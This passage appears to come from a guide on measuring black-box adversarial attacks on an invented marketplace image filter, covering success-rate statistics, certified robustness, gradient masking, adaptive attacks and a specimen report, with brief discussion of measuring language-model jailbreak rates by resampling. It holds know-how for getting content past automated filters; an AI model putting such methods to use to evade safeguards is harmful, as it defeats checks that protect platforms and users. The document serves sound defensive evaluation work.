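The 40 photographs that the filter missed from the start can change the result, depending on where they go.

| Calculation | Result | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| 312/960 | 32.5% | The success rate |
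| 312/1,000 | 31.2% | Photographs that pass only after alteration |
| (312 + 40)/1,000 | 35.2% | Photographs that pass, altered or not |

The last figure is 100% minus the robust accuracy. It is close to the success rate here only because the filter misses so few unaltered photographs. If the filter had missed 300 of them and the attack had succeeded on 32.5% of the other 700, this figure would be about 53%.

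Papers differ in which of these calculations they use. In *Evaluating the Evaluators*, Cinà, Pintor and colleagues (2025) divide by the total number of inputs in the dataset, so inputs the classifier already gets wrong would count as successes unless the tester removes them first. *Back in Black* (2021) notes that papers also set different conditions for success: a wrong answer, a query budget, a perturbation limit, or some combination.

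### The confidence interval

Another 960 photographs from the same source would probably give a slightly different rate. A 95% confidence interval shows how large that difference is likely to be. If evaluators repeated the test many times with fresh samples, about 95% of their intervals would contain the true rate.

NIST's *Confidence intervals* gives the Wilson formula, which works for almost any sample size and rate. For a measured rate p from n inputs, the two ends of the interval are

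[p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n),

with z = 1.96 for 95%. With p = 0.325 and n = 960, this is

(0.3270 ± 0.0297) / 1.0040,

or 29.6% to 35.5%.

Small samples give much wider intervals. An attack that succeeds on 50 of 100 inputs has an interval of 40% to 60%, and halving that width takes about four times as many inputs. *Where Can We Fool the Model's Mind?* (2026), which attacks models that read both images and text, reports Wilson intervals for tests of 100 inputs each. On one model, its attack succeeded 85% of the time and a rival attack 84%, and the paper advises caution about a gap that small. On another model, the same attack succeeded 70% of the time and the rival 20%, and the intervals were far apart.

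If no attack succeeds, the simpler formula p ± z√(p(1 − p)/n) gives an interval of 0% to 0%, which is wrong. For very few successes, NIST describes an exact method based on the binomial distribution. If the true rate were 3%, the chance of seeing no successes in 100 attacks would be 0.97¹⁰⁰, or just under 5%. So after no successes in 100 attacks, the true rate could still be about 3%, and the upper limit of a two-sided 95% interval is 3.6%.

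All these formulas assume that the inputs are independent. Suppose the 960 photographs came from 320 listings with three photographs each, and the attack always succeeded or failed on all three together. The test would then contain only 320 separate results, and the interval would widen to between 27.6% and 37.8%. Real listings would fall between this case and full independence. The evaluator can account for the dependence with a bootstrap, which repeatedly draws listings at random from the test, with repeats, and recalculates the rate each time. *Beyond Instruction Override* (2026) does this for attacks on AI agents. It draws 90 test cases 10,000 times, keeps all the variants of a case together, and takes the middle 95% of the resulting rates as the interval.

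### Drawing success curves

Cinà and colleagues warn that a success rate depends heavily on the chosen ε, so an attack may do well at one value and badly at another. Plotting the success rate against ε avoids relying on a single value. To draw this curve, the evaluator finds dᵢ, the smallest ℓ∞ distance at which the attack got photograph i past the filter within 5,000 queries. The success rate at any ε is the share of photographs with dᵢ ≤ ε. The marketplace test might produce these figures.

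| ε | Successes out of 960 | Success rate | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4/255 | 106 | 11.0% | 85.4% |
| 8/255 | 312 | 32.5% | 64.8% |
| 11/255 | 480 | 50.0% | 48.0% |
| 16/255 | 720 | 75.0% | 24.0% |
| 32/255 | 912 | 95.0% | 4.8% |

The evaluator plots the success rate against ε. The log of the planned test gives the points from 8/255 upwards, if the evaluator also confirms the larger changes, but the 4/255 point would take the full 4.8 million queries. Square Attack works at one fixed ε, so it needs a separate run for each point.

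The other curve keeps ε at 8/255 and shows how the success rate rises with the number of queries.

| Queries per photograph | Successes out of 960 | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 48 | 5.0% |
| 500 | 144 | 15.0% |
| 1,000 | 204 | 21.3% |
| 2,500 | 276 | 28.8% |
| 5,000 | 312 | 32.5% |

*There are No Bit Parts for Sign Bits in Black-Box Attacks* (2019) plots its success rates this way, up to 5,000 queries. In the invented figures, the second half of the budget still adds 36 photographs, so a seller with more queries would probably do better. If the curve were flat at the end, more queries would probably not help this attack much. Li and colleagues found in tests of Blacklight that, for some types of attack, most runs unfinished after 100,000 queries were still unfinished after 200,000 or 300,000.

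The early part of the curve can underestimate the success rate of an attack such as Square Attack, whose search schedule depends on the total query budget. An evaluator who wants the success rate at a smaller budget should run the attack with that budget.

A plot of success rate should show queries rather than iterations on its horizontal axis. Suya and colleagues show that attacks can rank differently when the limit is computing time on the attacker's own machine instead of the number of queries, and they recommend reporting success rates under both limits.

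### Median distance

Many papers on label-only attacks report the median distance instead of a success rate. On half of the inputs, the attack succeeded with a perturbation of this size or smaller, so the median is also the ε at which the success curve reaches 50%. In the marketplace table, the median is 11/255.

The median distance doesn't depend on a choice of ε, and a few very resistant photographs hardly affect it. If an attack finds no adversarial image for some photographs, the evaluator can treat their distances as infinite and still calculate the median, as long as fewer than half of the photographs are affected. Leaving them out would make the attack look stronger than it is.

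Two classifiers can have the same median distance but very different success rates. Suppose an attack on five photographs reaches these distances, in steps on the 0–255 scale.

| Classifier | Distances | Median | Success rate at 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2, 6, 11, 12, 13 | 11 | 40% |
| B | 9, 10, 11, 30, 60 | 11 | 0% |

A marketplace with a limit of 8/255 would much prefer classifier B. Chen and colleagues show the first and third quartiles around their medians, which would reveal part of this difference. They also plot success against distance. On the small photographs of CIFAR-10, about 70% of HopSkipJump's images were within 8/255 after 1,000 queries. The Boundary Attack needed 20,000 queries to reach the same rate.

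Cinà and colleagues say that results from different papers are hard to compare because some report medians and others report success rates at a fixed ε. They also warn against comparing models by the area under a robust accuracy curve, because that area depends on the model's clean accuracy, where the curve starts.

### Unfinished attacks and average queries

Papers often leave out attempts that ran out of queries when they calculate the average number of queries. *Reinforcement Learning Inspired Black-box Adversarial Attacks for Computer Vision*, from September 2026, still does this. This favours weak attacks, because the average for an attack that succeeds only on the easiest inputs excludes the inputs that need many queries.

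Andriushchenko and colleagues found an example when they compared Square Attack with SimBA, an attack from *Simple Black-box Adversarial Attacks* (2019) that adds or subtracts one pattern at a time. These are their results for ℓ2 attacks on Inception-v3 with a limit of 10,000 queries. The last column, calculated from their figures, counts each failure as 10,000 queries.

| Attack | Failure rate | Average over its own successes | Average over photographs where all the compared attacks succeeded | Average with failures at 10,000 |
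|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimBA | 35.5% | 651 | 647 | About 3,970 |
| Square Attack | 7.1% | 1,100 | 352 | About 1,730 |

By the usual average, SimBA looks much cheaper. On the same photographs, it used almost twice as many queries as Square Attack.

*Switching Transferable Gradient Directions for Query-Efficient Black-Box Adversarial Attacks* (2020) reports average query counts both with and without failed attacks, counting each failure as 10,000 queries. The average that includes failures is a lower bound, because we don't know how many queries the failed attacks would have needed. It also depends on the query budget, so the report has to state the budget too.

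Suppose the 312 successful attacks on the marketplace took 1,000 queries each on average, or 312,000 in total. The 648 failures used 5,000 each, or 3.24 million. The average over all 960 photographs is then 3,700 queries, and the median can only be reported as more than 5,000. Dividing all 3.55 million queries by the 312 successes gives about 11,400 queries per success. *COCO* (2016), a platform for comparing gradient-free optimisers, uses a similar method, adding the evaluations from failed runs to those of the next successful one. It notes that this makes sense only if the different problems are interchangeable. The figure of 11,400 therefore applies to a seller who can switch to another photograph after a failure, but not to one who needs a particular photograph to pass.

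If an attack stops for an outside reason, its outcome is unknown rather than a failure. If the evaluator's permission had expired after 300 successes, with 30 photographs still unfinished, the rate could have been from 300/960 to 330/960, or 31.3% to 34.4%. The report should give both ends of that range.

### Repeated random starts

Most attacks make random choices, so a photograph that survives one run may not survive the next. An evaluator can run the attack several times with new random choices and count a success if any run works. If a run has probability p of succeeding on a photograph, the chance that at least one of K independent runs succeeds is

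1 − (1 − p)^K.

The effect of repeated runs on the overall success rate depends on how p, the probability that a single run succeeds, varies between photographs. If p is 32.5% for all 960, five runs per photograph raise the success rate from 32.5% to 86%. If the attack always works on 312 photographs and never on the others, the rate stays at 32.5%. One run per photograph can't distinguish these cases, so it is worth repeating the attack on a sample of photographs.

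Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues found a similar effect in language models in *Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026). They sent 100 harmful requests to two versions of Llama 2 at different randomness settings. The average chance that a single response complied stayed near 20% except at the most random settings. But the share of requests with at least one compliant response out of 49 rose with randomness, because more requests had a small chance of compliance instead of almost none.

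Restarts can greatly change the results for image classifiers too. Andriushchenko and colleagues attacked a network trained to resist changes to handwritten digits, limiting each perturbation to an ℓ2 norm of 2.5. Its robust accuracy under PGD, the standard white-box attack, was 69.2% with one random start, 51.3% with 10 and 36.0% with 100. A single run of Square Attack reduced it to 2.4%, so trying a different kind of attack can be more useful than restarting the same one.

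All the starts have to share the query budget. The marketplace evaluator could make five runs of 1,000 queries each, but five runs of 5,000 would be a test with a budget of 25,000. *COCO* notes that restarts tend to raise the success rate, but the extra successes take more queries. The report should state the number of starts, the average success rate for one start, and the rate at which at least one start succeeds. Five runs on each of 960 photographs give a sample of 960, not 4,800, because the confidence interval depends on the number of different photographs tested.

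### Comparing two versions of a classifier

When the marketplace updates its filter, the evaluator should run a fresh attack on each version, using the same photographs for both. Suppose both versions catch 940 of the unaltered photographs.

| | New version fooled | New version not fooled |
|---|---|---|
| Old version fooled | 230 | 75 |
| Old version not fooled | 45 | 590 |

The attack succeeds on 305 photographs against the old version (32.4%) and 275 against the new one (29.3%), a difference of 3.2 percentage points. Treating the results as two separate samples gives a 95% interval for the improvement of about −1.0 to 7.4 points, which includes zero.

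That calculation ignores the pairing. The 820 photographs with the same result for both versions don't help show which is better. Of the other 120, 75 favoured the new version and 45 favoured the old one. If the versions were equally good, a split at least this uneven would occur less than 1% of the time. Newcombe's score interval, a version of the Wilson interval for paired results, puts the improvement at 0.9 to 5.5 percentage points. *Language-Based Agent Control* (2026) uses this interval to compare two systems on the same tasks.

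The success rate alone can also make a worse filter look better. Suppose that, after an update, the filter misses 60 unaltered photographs that it previously missed only when the attack altered them. It now catches 900 unaltered photographs, and the attack succeeds on 252 of them. The success rate falls from 32.5% to 28%, but robust accuracy is still 64.8%, and sellers can get 60 more photographs through without any attack. A comparison of versions should therefore include clean and robust accuracy on all 1,000 photographs.

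### Results by class

A single rate can hide large differences between kinds of goods. The 312 successes might break down as follows.

| Goods | Photographs | Successes | Success rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weapons | 500 | 110 | 22% | 18.6% to 25.8% |
| Medicines | 300 | 120 | 40% | 34.6% to 45.6% |
| Ivory | 140 | 70 | 50% | 41.8% to 58.2% |
| Fireworks | 20 | 12 | 60% | 38.7% to 78.1% |

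The overall rate depends on the mix of classes, and would have been 43% instead of 32.5% if the four classes had been equally common. Fireworks have the highest measured rate, but with only 20 photographs, the evaluator can't tell whether they are really easier to get past the filter than ivory or medicines. *Confidently Wrong* (2026), a study of detectors for attacks on language models, uses a rule that might suit small classes. It reports estimates of how severe the misses are only when there are at least ten misses. Fireworks would just pass that rule, so the evaluator still needs the interval. With many classes, the evaluator should also expect about one in 20 intervals to exclude the true rate by chance.

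Even a clear difference may come from the photographs rather than the goods. If the ivory photographs were darker or more cluttered, that might make them easier to get past the filter. Chouldechova and colleagues compare this problem to giving a beginner's test in one subject and a graduate test in another. Comparing the classes is more meaningful if each contains a fair sample of what sellers upload, because the rates then measure how the filter performs in use.

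### Comparing rates from different tests

Chouldechova and colleagues argue that success rates can be compared only if they estimate quantities that are meaningful to compare and each test measures its quantity accurately. Their examples are jailbreaks, which try to get a language model to comply with requests it should refuse, but much of the argument also applies to classifiers.

One published comparison gave one jailbreak a success rate of 89% and another 31%. The first was scored on the most promising of 392 responses to each request, while the second was scored on a single response. A request with a 1% chance of success per response would succeed at least once in 392 tries about 98% of the time. For classifiers, the equivalent mistake is to compare attacks with different query budgets, numbers of restarts, values of ε or success criteria.

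They also found that sending each unaltered request 50 times, and sampling very random responses, succeeded on 83% of the requests, close to the 88% reported for the best jailbreak in an earlier study. Resending a photograph achieves nothing against a classifier that always gives the same answer to the same image. A suitable baseline would be to submit up to 5,000 random changes to each photograph, all within 8/255, and measure the share of photographs that pass. The difference between that rate and the attack's rate shows how much the search contributes.

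The test inputs can also be wrong. Chouldechova and colleagues examined ten supposedly harmful requests about politics and judged that only one would clearly break the provider's rules if answered. A photograph of a toy knife in the marketplace's test set would cause a similar problem. If the filter flagged it by mistake, an attack that got it through would correct the error but still be counted as a success.

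Their point about judges applies only partly. A jailbreak test needs a person or a model to decide whether each response is harmful, whereas a classifier's label is there to read. But someone still has to check whether an altered photograph shows the goods or an altered review keeps its meaning. If a judge accepts a share t of real successes and a share f of false ones, and the true success rate is α, the measured rate averages

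tα + f(1 − α).

Suppose the true attack success rate is 50% in two tests. If the judge in the first test accepts 90% of real successes and wrongly accepts 30% of failures, the measured rate is 60%. If the judge in the second accepts 76% of real successes and 16% of failures, the measured rate is 46%, although both judges are right 80% of the time. Evaluators therefore need to check a judge's errors separately for each attack and classifier they compare.

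Differences in software can also make a comparison unfair. Cinà and colleagues scored gradient-based attacks by how close they came to the best results of all the attacks tested, with 100% as the top score. On CIFAR-10, APGD scored 90.9% in one library's version and 26% in another's. Two tests reported under the same attack name may therefore have used attacks of very different strength, so a fair comparison needs the same code and settings.

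## What high and low success rates show

Each of the 312 photographs that got past the marketplace filter proves that the filter failed, because the banned goods are visible and the developer can confirm the result by uploading the file again. The other 648 show only that one attack, with 5,000 queries and changes of at most 8/255, didn't find a version that passes.

### Why robust accuracy is an upper bound

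The filter's true robust accuracy on the 1,000 photographs is at most 64.8%, because the attack has already found 312 failures and only 648 photographs survived. It could be as low as zero, because a better attack might find failures among the survivors. A photograph with 150,528 values has up to 2¹⁵⁰⁵²⁸ altered versions in which every value moves by exactly eight steps, and 5,000 queries cover almost none of them. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* explains that one working attack is enough to refute a defence, while its developer has to show that no attack can work.

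The bound can be far from the true value. Eykholt and colleagues attacked two versions of a small image classifier at 8/255, one trained normally and one trained on adversarial examples. The table shows the accuracy of each.

| Training | Unaltered images | Under Square Attack | Under white-box PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 93.07% | 42.67% | 2.25% |
| On adversarial examples | 82.60% | 81.32% | 51.59% |

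A tester using only Square Attack would have reported a 1.5% success rate on the second network, compared with 37.5% for PGD. The Square Attack run probably used few queries, because with 5,000 it cut the accuracy of a comparable network, Carmon's, from 89.69% to 66.63%. The PGD figure may also understate the network's vulnerability. In separate trials that continued until the attack succeeded, both attacks fooled the network on all 100 images. Either its true robust accuracy is far below 51.59%, or the repeated rounds let the total change to an image grow beyond 8/255.

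When several attacks give different robust accuracies for the same inputs and limits, each is an upper bound on the true value, so the lowest is the closest to it and averaging them makes no sense.

A high success rate is stronger evidence than a low one, provided that people have checked the altered images and that the classifier's answers aren't random. But it doesn't predict how often ordinary uploads will get past the filter, because an attack finds changes that would almost never occur by chance. At ε = 0.05, the best label-only attacks fool ordinary ImageNet networks on nearly every photograph, so a rate of 97% at that limit mostly shows that the developer took no special measures against them.

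### Lower bounds from certified methods

A certified method instead reports the share of inputs on which no change within a stated distance can succeed, however many queries an attacker makes. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, obtained such figures for ImageNet by building a new classifier on top of an existing one. To label a photograph, the new classifier adds random Gaussian noise to many copies of it, runs the existing classifier on each copy and returns the most common label.

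A small change to the photograph can't swing this vote far, because the noisy copies of the original and of the altered version overlap heavily. Let p_A be the probability that a noisy copy gets the most common label, p_B the probability for the runner-up, and σ the standard deviation of the noise. The label then can't change within an ℓ2 distance of

R = (σ/2) × [Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)],

where Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on the normal curve.

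Suppose a two-class filter flags 90% of the noisy copies of a photograph when σ = 0.5. Φ⁻¹(0.90) is 1.28 and Φ⁻¹(0.10) is −1.28, so R is 0.25 × 2.56, or 0.64. In the worst case, the decision boundary is flat and the change moves the photograph straight towards it. A change of length 0.64 would then lower the share of flagged copies from 90% to 50%, and any shorter change would leave a majority flagged.

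That distance is small for a large photograph. Spread evenly over 150,528 values, it changes each by less than half a step on the 0–255 scale, whereas the marketplace's limit allows a change of eight steps in every value, which is an ℓ2 distance of up to 12.2. Cohen and colleagues obtained these results on ImageNet, using the best noise level for each distance.

| ℓ2 distance | Certified accuracy | Accuracy on unaltered photographs |
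|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 49% | 67% |
| 1.0 | 37% | 57% |
| 2.0 | 19% | 57% |
| 3.0 | 12% | 44% |

More noise extends the guarantee to larger perturbations but lowers the classifier's accuracy. The guarantee also has a small chance of being wrong, because the classifier estimates p_A and p_B from a sample of noisy copies. Using more copies reduces that chance.

Certified accuracy is a lower bound on robust accuracy, because a photograph without a certificate may still be safe. If an attack on the smoothed classifier left 60% of the photographs correctly labelled at a distance of 0.5, the true robust accuracy would lie between the certified 49% and 60%.

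Smoothing needs only labels from the existing classifier, so an outsider could in principle apply it to the marketplace filter. But the certificate would cover the vote over noisy copies, while the deployed filter classifies each photograph only once. A filter not trained on noisy images would also misclassify many of the copies. Other methods certify a network directly, but in 2019 Cohen and colleagues knew of no exact method that worked on networks with much more than 100,000 activations. The NIST taxonomy (2025) still lists the amount of computation required as the weakness of formal verification. For most deployed filters, then, an evaluator has an upper bound from attacks and no useful lower bound.

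### Gradient masking and defensive distillation

An upper bound is especially misleading when the attack fails for a reason that has nothing to do with robustness. Defensive distillation, a defence from 2016, is the standard example. It relies on a setting called temperature, T, in the formula that turns a network's raw scores into probabilities:

probability of class i = exp(sᵢ/T) / Σ exp(sⱼ/T).

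The developer trains one network at a high temperature, trains a second network of the same design to reproduce the first one's probabilities at that temperature, and then deploys the second at a temperature of 1.

Distillation seemed to work very well at first. Brendel and colleagues write that the success rate of gradient-based attacks fell from nearly 100% to 0.5%. It fell because of the change in temperature. Suppose that, at T = 20, the distilled network gives an image a 95.3% probability of being a cat and a 4.7% probability of being a dog. The raw scores then differ by 60, since 60/20 = 3 and 1/(1 + e⁻³) = 0.953. At T = 1, the same difference gives "dog" a probability of about 10⁻²⁶, and a computer rounds the probability of "cat" to exactly 1. The gradient of the usual training loss is then zero, so an attack that follows it has no direction to move in. The label still changes at the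 same place, where the two raw scores are equal.

Gradient attacks on the raw scores brought the success rate back to almost 100%. The Boundary Attack doesn't need that change, because it never uses the gradient or the scores. Brendel and colleagues compared it with the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which computes the gradient once and moves every value up or down by the same amount, depending on the gradient's sign. Their figures are median squared ℓ2 distances per value.

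| Attack | MNIST, ordinary | MNIST, distilled | CIFAR-10, ordinary | CIFAR-10, distilled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 4.2 × 10⁻² | Fails | 2.5 × 10⁻⁵ | Fails |
| Boundary Attack | 3.6 × 10⁻³ | 4.2 × 10⁻³ | 5.6 × 10⁻⁶ | 1.3 × 10⁻⁵ |

On MNIST, distillation made the necessary perturbation about 8% longer. On CIFAR-10 it made the perturbation about 52% longer, which more than doubled the squared distance. Brendel and colleagues call the sizes fairly similar, which understates the difference on CIFAR-10. But the root-mean-square change there was still tiny, rising from 0.6 to 0.9 of a step on the 0–255 scale. Because there was only one distilled network per dataset, some of the increase may come from the new training run rather than from distillation.

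Many later defences had the same flaw. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* examined nine defences from ICLR 2018, a machine-learning conference, and found that seven relied on masked gradients. Some used operations without a usable gradient, some used randomness, and some chained so many computations that the gradient vanished or exploded. The paper's attacks broke six of the seven completely and the other partly. Adversarial training by Madry and colleagues, which doesn't mask gradients, kept 47% accuracy on CIFAR-10 against perturbations of about 8/255.

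### Warning signs of a weak test

Several patterns in the results suggest that an attack failed because it searched badly. The table lists those from *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* and adds one for query budgets.

| Warning sign | Likely cause | Follow-up |
|---|---|---|
| The success rate stays low and flat as the query budget grows | The search is stuck, or its settings are wrong | Run the same code on an ordinary network with published results, then try a different kind of attack |
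| A much larger ε barely raises the success rate | The attack isn't using the extra room, or the gradients are masked | Measure the changes in the submitted files and restart the search at the larger ε |
| With no limit on the change, success stays below 100% | The attack has a fault | Find the fault before reporting any rate |
| A label-only or score-based attack beats a white-box one | The gradients are masked | Attack the raw scores, or estimate the slope over a wider area |
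| Random changes succeed where the attack fails | The attack searches badly, or the answers are random | Resend the original images to measure random errors |
| A one-step gradient attack beats a many-step one | The longer search is stuck | Use more steps, other step sizes and several starts |

Some of these checks work less well for label-only attacks. The Boundary Attack starts from an image that already gets the wrong answer, so with no limit on distance from the original photograph, it succeeds whenever it finds a starting image. Its success rate then doesn't measure how well it searches. A better check is whether that distance keeps falling as the attack continues.

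Comparing the results with those of a white-box attack requires the developer's help and some judgement. If only the label-only attack breaks a handful of images, the difference could be due to chance. The difference is clearer on Xiao's network, where Square Attack did much better than the gradient attacks in AutoAttack. Even if the white-box attack does better, the network's gradients may still be partly masked. These checks can reveal a bad test, but a test that shows no sign of a problem may still be weak.

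### Adaptive attacks

An adaptive attack is tailored to a particular defence. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) report that almost no defences faced such attacks in 2017, about a third did in 2018, and nearly all did by 2020. They examined 13 recent defences, most of which had passed their developers' own adaptive tests, and substantially lowered the accuracy of every one. The developers acknowledged that the attacks worked, except for one team that didn't reply.

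One of these defences, k-Winners-Take-All, keeps only the k largest values in each layer of a network and sets the rest to zero. A tiny change to the input can alter which values are largest, so the output jumps and the gradient at any one point is useless. Its developers reported 50.0% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 when they combined it with adversarial training. They ran gradient attacks for only 20 to 40 steps and relied on transfer attacks as their gradient-free check. Tramèr and colleagues averaged the slope over 20,000 random points around each image, which smooths out the jumps, and cut the accuracy to 0.16%. They say their biggest concern with the original test was that it left out score-based and label-only attacks. They also warn that transfer attacks typically succeed less than half the time, so they can't refute a claim of 50% robust accuracy.

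Another defence tried to detect adversarial images by adding noise to each image and rejecting those whose scores changed unusually. Its developers reported that it detected 71.4% of attacks. Common attacks are easy to detect this way because they produce images that are either very close to the decision boundary or classified with abnormally high confidence. Tramèr and colleagues instead searched for altered images whose scores matched those of an ordinary image from another class. The defence detected at most 17% of these, and none after the attack also accounted for the added noise. Label-only attacks finish very close to the boundary, so a similar filter might reject all of their images and still be easy to fool in another way.

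In a third case, a classifier that used random sampling mislabelled the same unaltered image 5% to 10% of the time, so anyone could eventually get a wrong answer just by resubmitting it.

Tramèr and colleagues conclude that nobody can automate adaptive attacks, since no single strategy would have broken all 13 defences they tested. This limits what AutoAttack or any other fixed set of attacks can show about an unfamiliar system. Adaptive attacks can also be wrong. According to a 2025 note, one such attack on multi-resolution self-ensembles exceeded its own perturbation limit.

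The marketplace evaluator imitates a seller with no inside knowledge, so the 32.5% success rate comes from an attack that isn't adaptive. If the developer wants to know how the filter would perform once sellers learn how it works, the evaluator needs to run a second test based on a description of the pipeline.

### What real attackers do

Evidence on real attackers gives developers some reason to doubt that optimised perturbations are the most urgent problem. Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2022) argue in *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* that attackers mostly use simple tactics and that security teams have therefore given defences against adversarial examples a low priority. The researchers searched the AI Incident Database, a public collection of harms involving AI, and found no incident they could trace to adversarial examples.

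Apruzzese and colleagues also carried out the phishing study mentioned earlier, which found 100 adversarial examples among 4,600 uncertain webpages that a company's detector had passed to human analysts. According to NIST, the attackers used simple edits such as cropping, without any optimisation. The vast majority of the uncertain pages were unlike anything in the training data. Their slides give a figure of 9,000 uncertain samples for July 2022, so the two counts may refer to different stages of the review.

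The 100 examples can't show how common optimised attacks are. *Do Users fall for Real Adversarial Phishing?* (Draganovic, Dambra and colleagues, 2023) describes a commercial detector that blocks pages with high scores, passes those with low scores and queues only the ones in between. If the detector in the case study worked the same way, a page that an attacker had optimised to a low score would never have reached an analyst. An attack that stopped just below the blocking threshold would have been queued, but an analyst might not have noticed a faint pattern. Apruzzese and colleagues acknowledge that they can't prove whether real attackers compute gradients.

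Attackers who don't compute gradients may still query a system many times. In a 2021 contest, teams had to get phishing pages past a detector with as few queries as possible. The winners used 320 queries and the third-placed team used 608, and both relied on their own expertise. Of the leading teams, the third-placed team submitted first and the winners last. Apruzzese and colleagues conclude that query counts alone are a poor measure of an attacker's effort because an attack that uses few queries can take a lot of a person's time.

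Other frauds have been similarly low-tech. According to NIST, the identity-checking company ID.me found more than 80,000 attempts to fool its face checks with masks, deepfakes or pictures of other people in the second half of 2020. Prosecutors say that a man in New Jersey used wigs to get fake driving licences verified as part of a $2.5 million fraud. Evasion is a real crime, but the documented cases don't look much like a search for the smallest change to a photograph.

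A phishing page that fools the detector must still fool a person. Draganovic and colleagues showed 126 people real pages that had evaded a commercial detector, without telling them that the study was about phishing. Some pages deceived most participants, including IT experts, while others were easy to spot. In *Are Adversarial Phishing Webpages a Threat in Reality?*, Yuan, Hao and colleagues (2024) compared altered and unaltered phishing pages in two studies with 470 participants. Pages with three kinds of laboratory alteration, such as a new background or extra images at the foot of the page, deceived people about as often as unaltered phishing pages did. Added typos were easier to notice, as were pages altered by real attackers. Yuan and colleagues told participants to look for phishing, so people would probably miss more of it in ordinary use.

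These results support both sides. The crude changes that attackers make today lose them some victims, which lowers the present risk but also gives attackers a reason to switch to subtler changes if tools make those easy enough to make.

### The dispute over worst-case testing

A strong argument for worst-case testing is that records of past attacks show only what attackers needed to do against past defences. Attackers don't need to optimise a perturbation while cropping works, but they will look for another method once the developer blocks it. The records are also incomplete, because a successful evasion may leave no trace. The strongest available attack is therefore a better guide than last month's phishing pages for a developer choosing a defence that has to last for years.

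In their 2024 critique, Eykholt and colleagues accept that a perfectly secure model would be ideal, but argue that demanding one has held back practical defences. Researchers assume attackers who can query a model freely, then reject any defence that such attackers might one day break. All 31 evasion defences in IBM's Adversarial Robustness Toolbox, a software library, either change the model or filter its inputs, and none uses ordinary security measures such as monitoring accounts. Eykholt and colleagues counted 21 papers on evasion attacks and four on evasion defences at two major security conferences in 2023.

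Eykholt and colleagues also respond to the objection that a defence has to hold against every attack while an attack has to work only once. They say this ignores the constraints on real attackers, and cite *Towards more Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security* (2023) in support. They are right about deployed systems, where a monitor that stops 76 of 100 attacks is useful even if an expert can get around it. But their argument doesn't weaken the findings on broken defences. k-Winners-Take-All failed under the conditions that its own developers had chosen, so assuming a more realistic attacker wouldn't make the claim of 50% accuracy true.

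Researchers still complain that defences are neglected. *AI Security Research Should Better Incentivize Defense Research* (2026) counts the papers cited in surveys of the field. A 2023 survey of attacks that infer private training data cites 45 attack papers and six defence papers, but a survey of certified robustness from the same year cites 19 attack papers and 162 defence papers. The balance depends heavily on the subject, and citation counts can't show whether good defences went unpublished or didn't exist.

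For the marketplace, a simple extra test would help show how much the 32.5% success rate matters. The evaluator could apply ten ordinary edits, such as crops, blurs and partial masks, to each of the 960 photographs and check that the goods remain recognisable. If those edits got 300 photographs past the filter, the developer should address the edits first, because any seller can crop a picture in seconds. If they got only 15 past, a determined seller would gain a lot from the perturbation attack, and the developer would have a much stronger reason to train the filter against it.

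## Reporting the results to the developer

The developer of the marketplace filter can't do much with a success rate of 32.5% alone. To confirm the failures, they need the altered images and the version of the filter that passed them. To decide whether a fix is worth the money, they also need to know what a seller would have to do to get the same result.

### What to put in the report

The developer can check a result most quickly by resending a saved image to the filter. The evaluator should supply every successful image with its original, in a lossless format, along with a hash of each file. A chat app or word processor may compress the images and erase the changes, and the filter would then flag an image that had passed during testing. The developer can compare the hashes to check whether the files arrived intact.

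To reproduce the rate, the developer has to rerun the attack with the original photographs, the exact version of the attack code, and the same settings and random seeds. The same seeds produce the same queries only while the filter returns the same outputs, so the rerun probably won't find the same images if the developer has since updated the filter.

The evaluator should include the failed attacks too. With the distance and query count for each of the 960 photographs, the developer can redraw the success curves and see which goods need the most work.

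Many reports leave out more basic facts. In *FLARE-AI*, Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026) compared 12 systems for reporting AI flaws, run by developers, security agencies and incident databases. Developers told them that to fix a flaw, they need to know the model's name and version, how the reporter accessed it (such as through a website or another company's product) and where the reporter is, because laws differ by place. Most of the forms ask only for the model's name or leave the other details to a free-text box. The method of access matters for the marketplace too, since its phone app might shrink photographs that its website accepts at full size.

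Some evidence must stay out of the report. In many countries it is illegal to possess sexual images of children, even as proof that a filter missed them. Longpre and colleagues found that few reporting systems give guidance on this, so anyone testing such a filter should get legal advice before starting.

### A specimen report

The version number, dates and some of the counts below are new to the invented example.

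| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Finding | Small changes to photographs of banned goods get many of them past the filter |
| System | Filter version 7.3, whole live pipeline, reached through the website's upload page |
| Dates | 5 to 8 October 2026 |
| Attacker imitated | A seller with an ordinary account and no inside knowledge, who sees only "flagged" or "not flagged" |
| Criterion | The filter passes the image twice, and two reviewers still recognise the goods |
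| Limits | Changes of at most 8/255 in ℓ∞, measured in the submitted file; 5,000 queries per photograph |
| Attack | ADBA for up to 2,500 queries, then HopSkipJump's ℓ∞ version for up to 2,500; code, settings and seeds attached |
| Sample | 1,000 photographs from listings that moderators or buyers reported; the filter caught 960 unaltered |
| Result | 312 of 960, or 32.5% (95% interval 29.6% to 35.5%); robust accuracy at most 64.8% |
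| Success by queries | 5.0% after 100 (3.8% to 6.6%), 21.3% after 1,000 (18.8% to 23.9%), 28.8% after 2,500 (26.0% to 31.7%) |
| Success by distance | Full curve attached, from 8/255 upwards |
| Queries | 3.55 million, of which the filter flagged 2.13 million (60%) |
| Success before the tenth flagged upload | 11 of 960, or 1.1% (0.6% to 2.0%) |
| Comparisons | Ten ordinary edits, such as crops and blurs, got 15 of the 960 past; 5,000 random changes each got 1 of 100 past |
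| Controls | 20 near-boundary images, five times an hour; no sign of an update or of random answers |
| Final check | 309 of the 312 images still passed on the last day |
| Not tested | Attackers who know how the filter works; larger changes; harmless photographs that the filter flags |
| Proposed severity | Low if ten flagged uploads end a seller's account, high if a suspended seller can easily open new ones |

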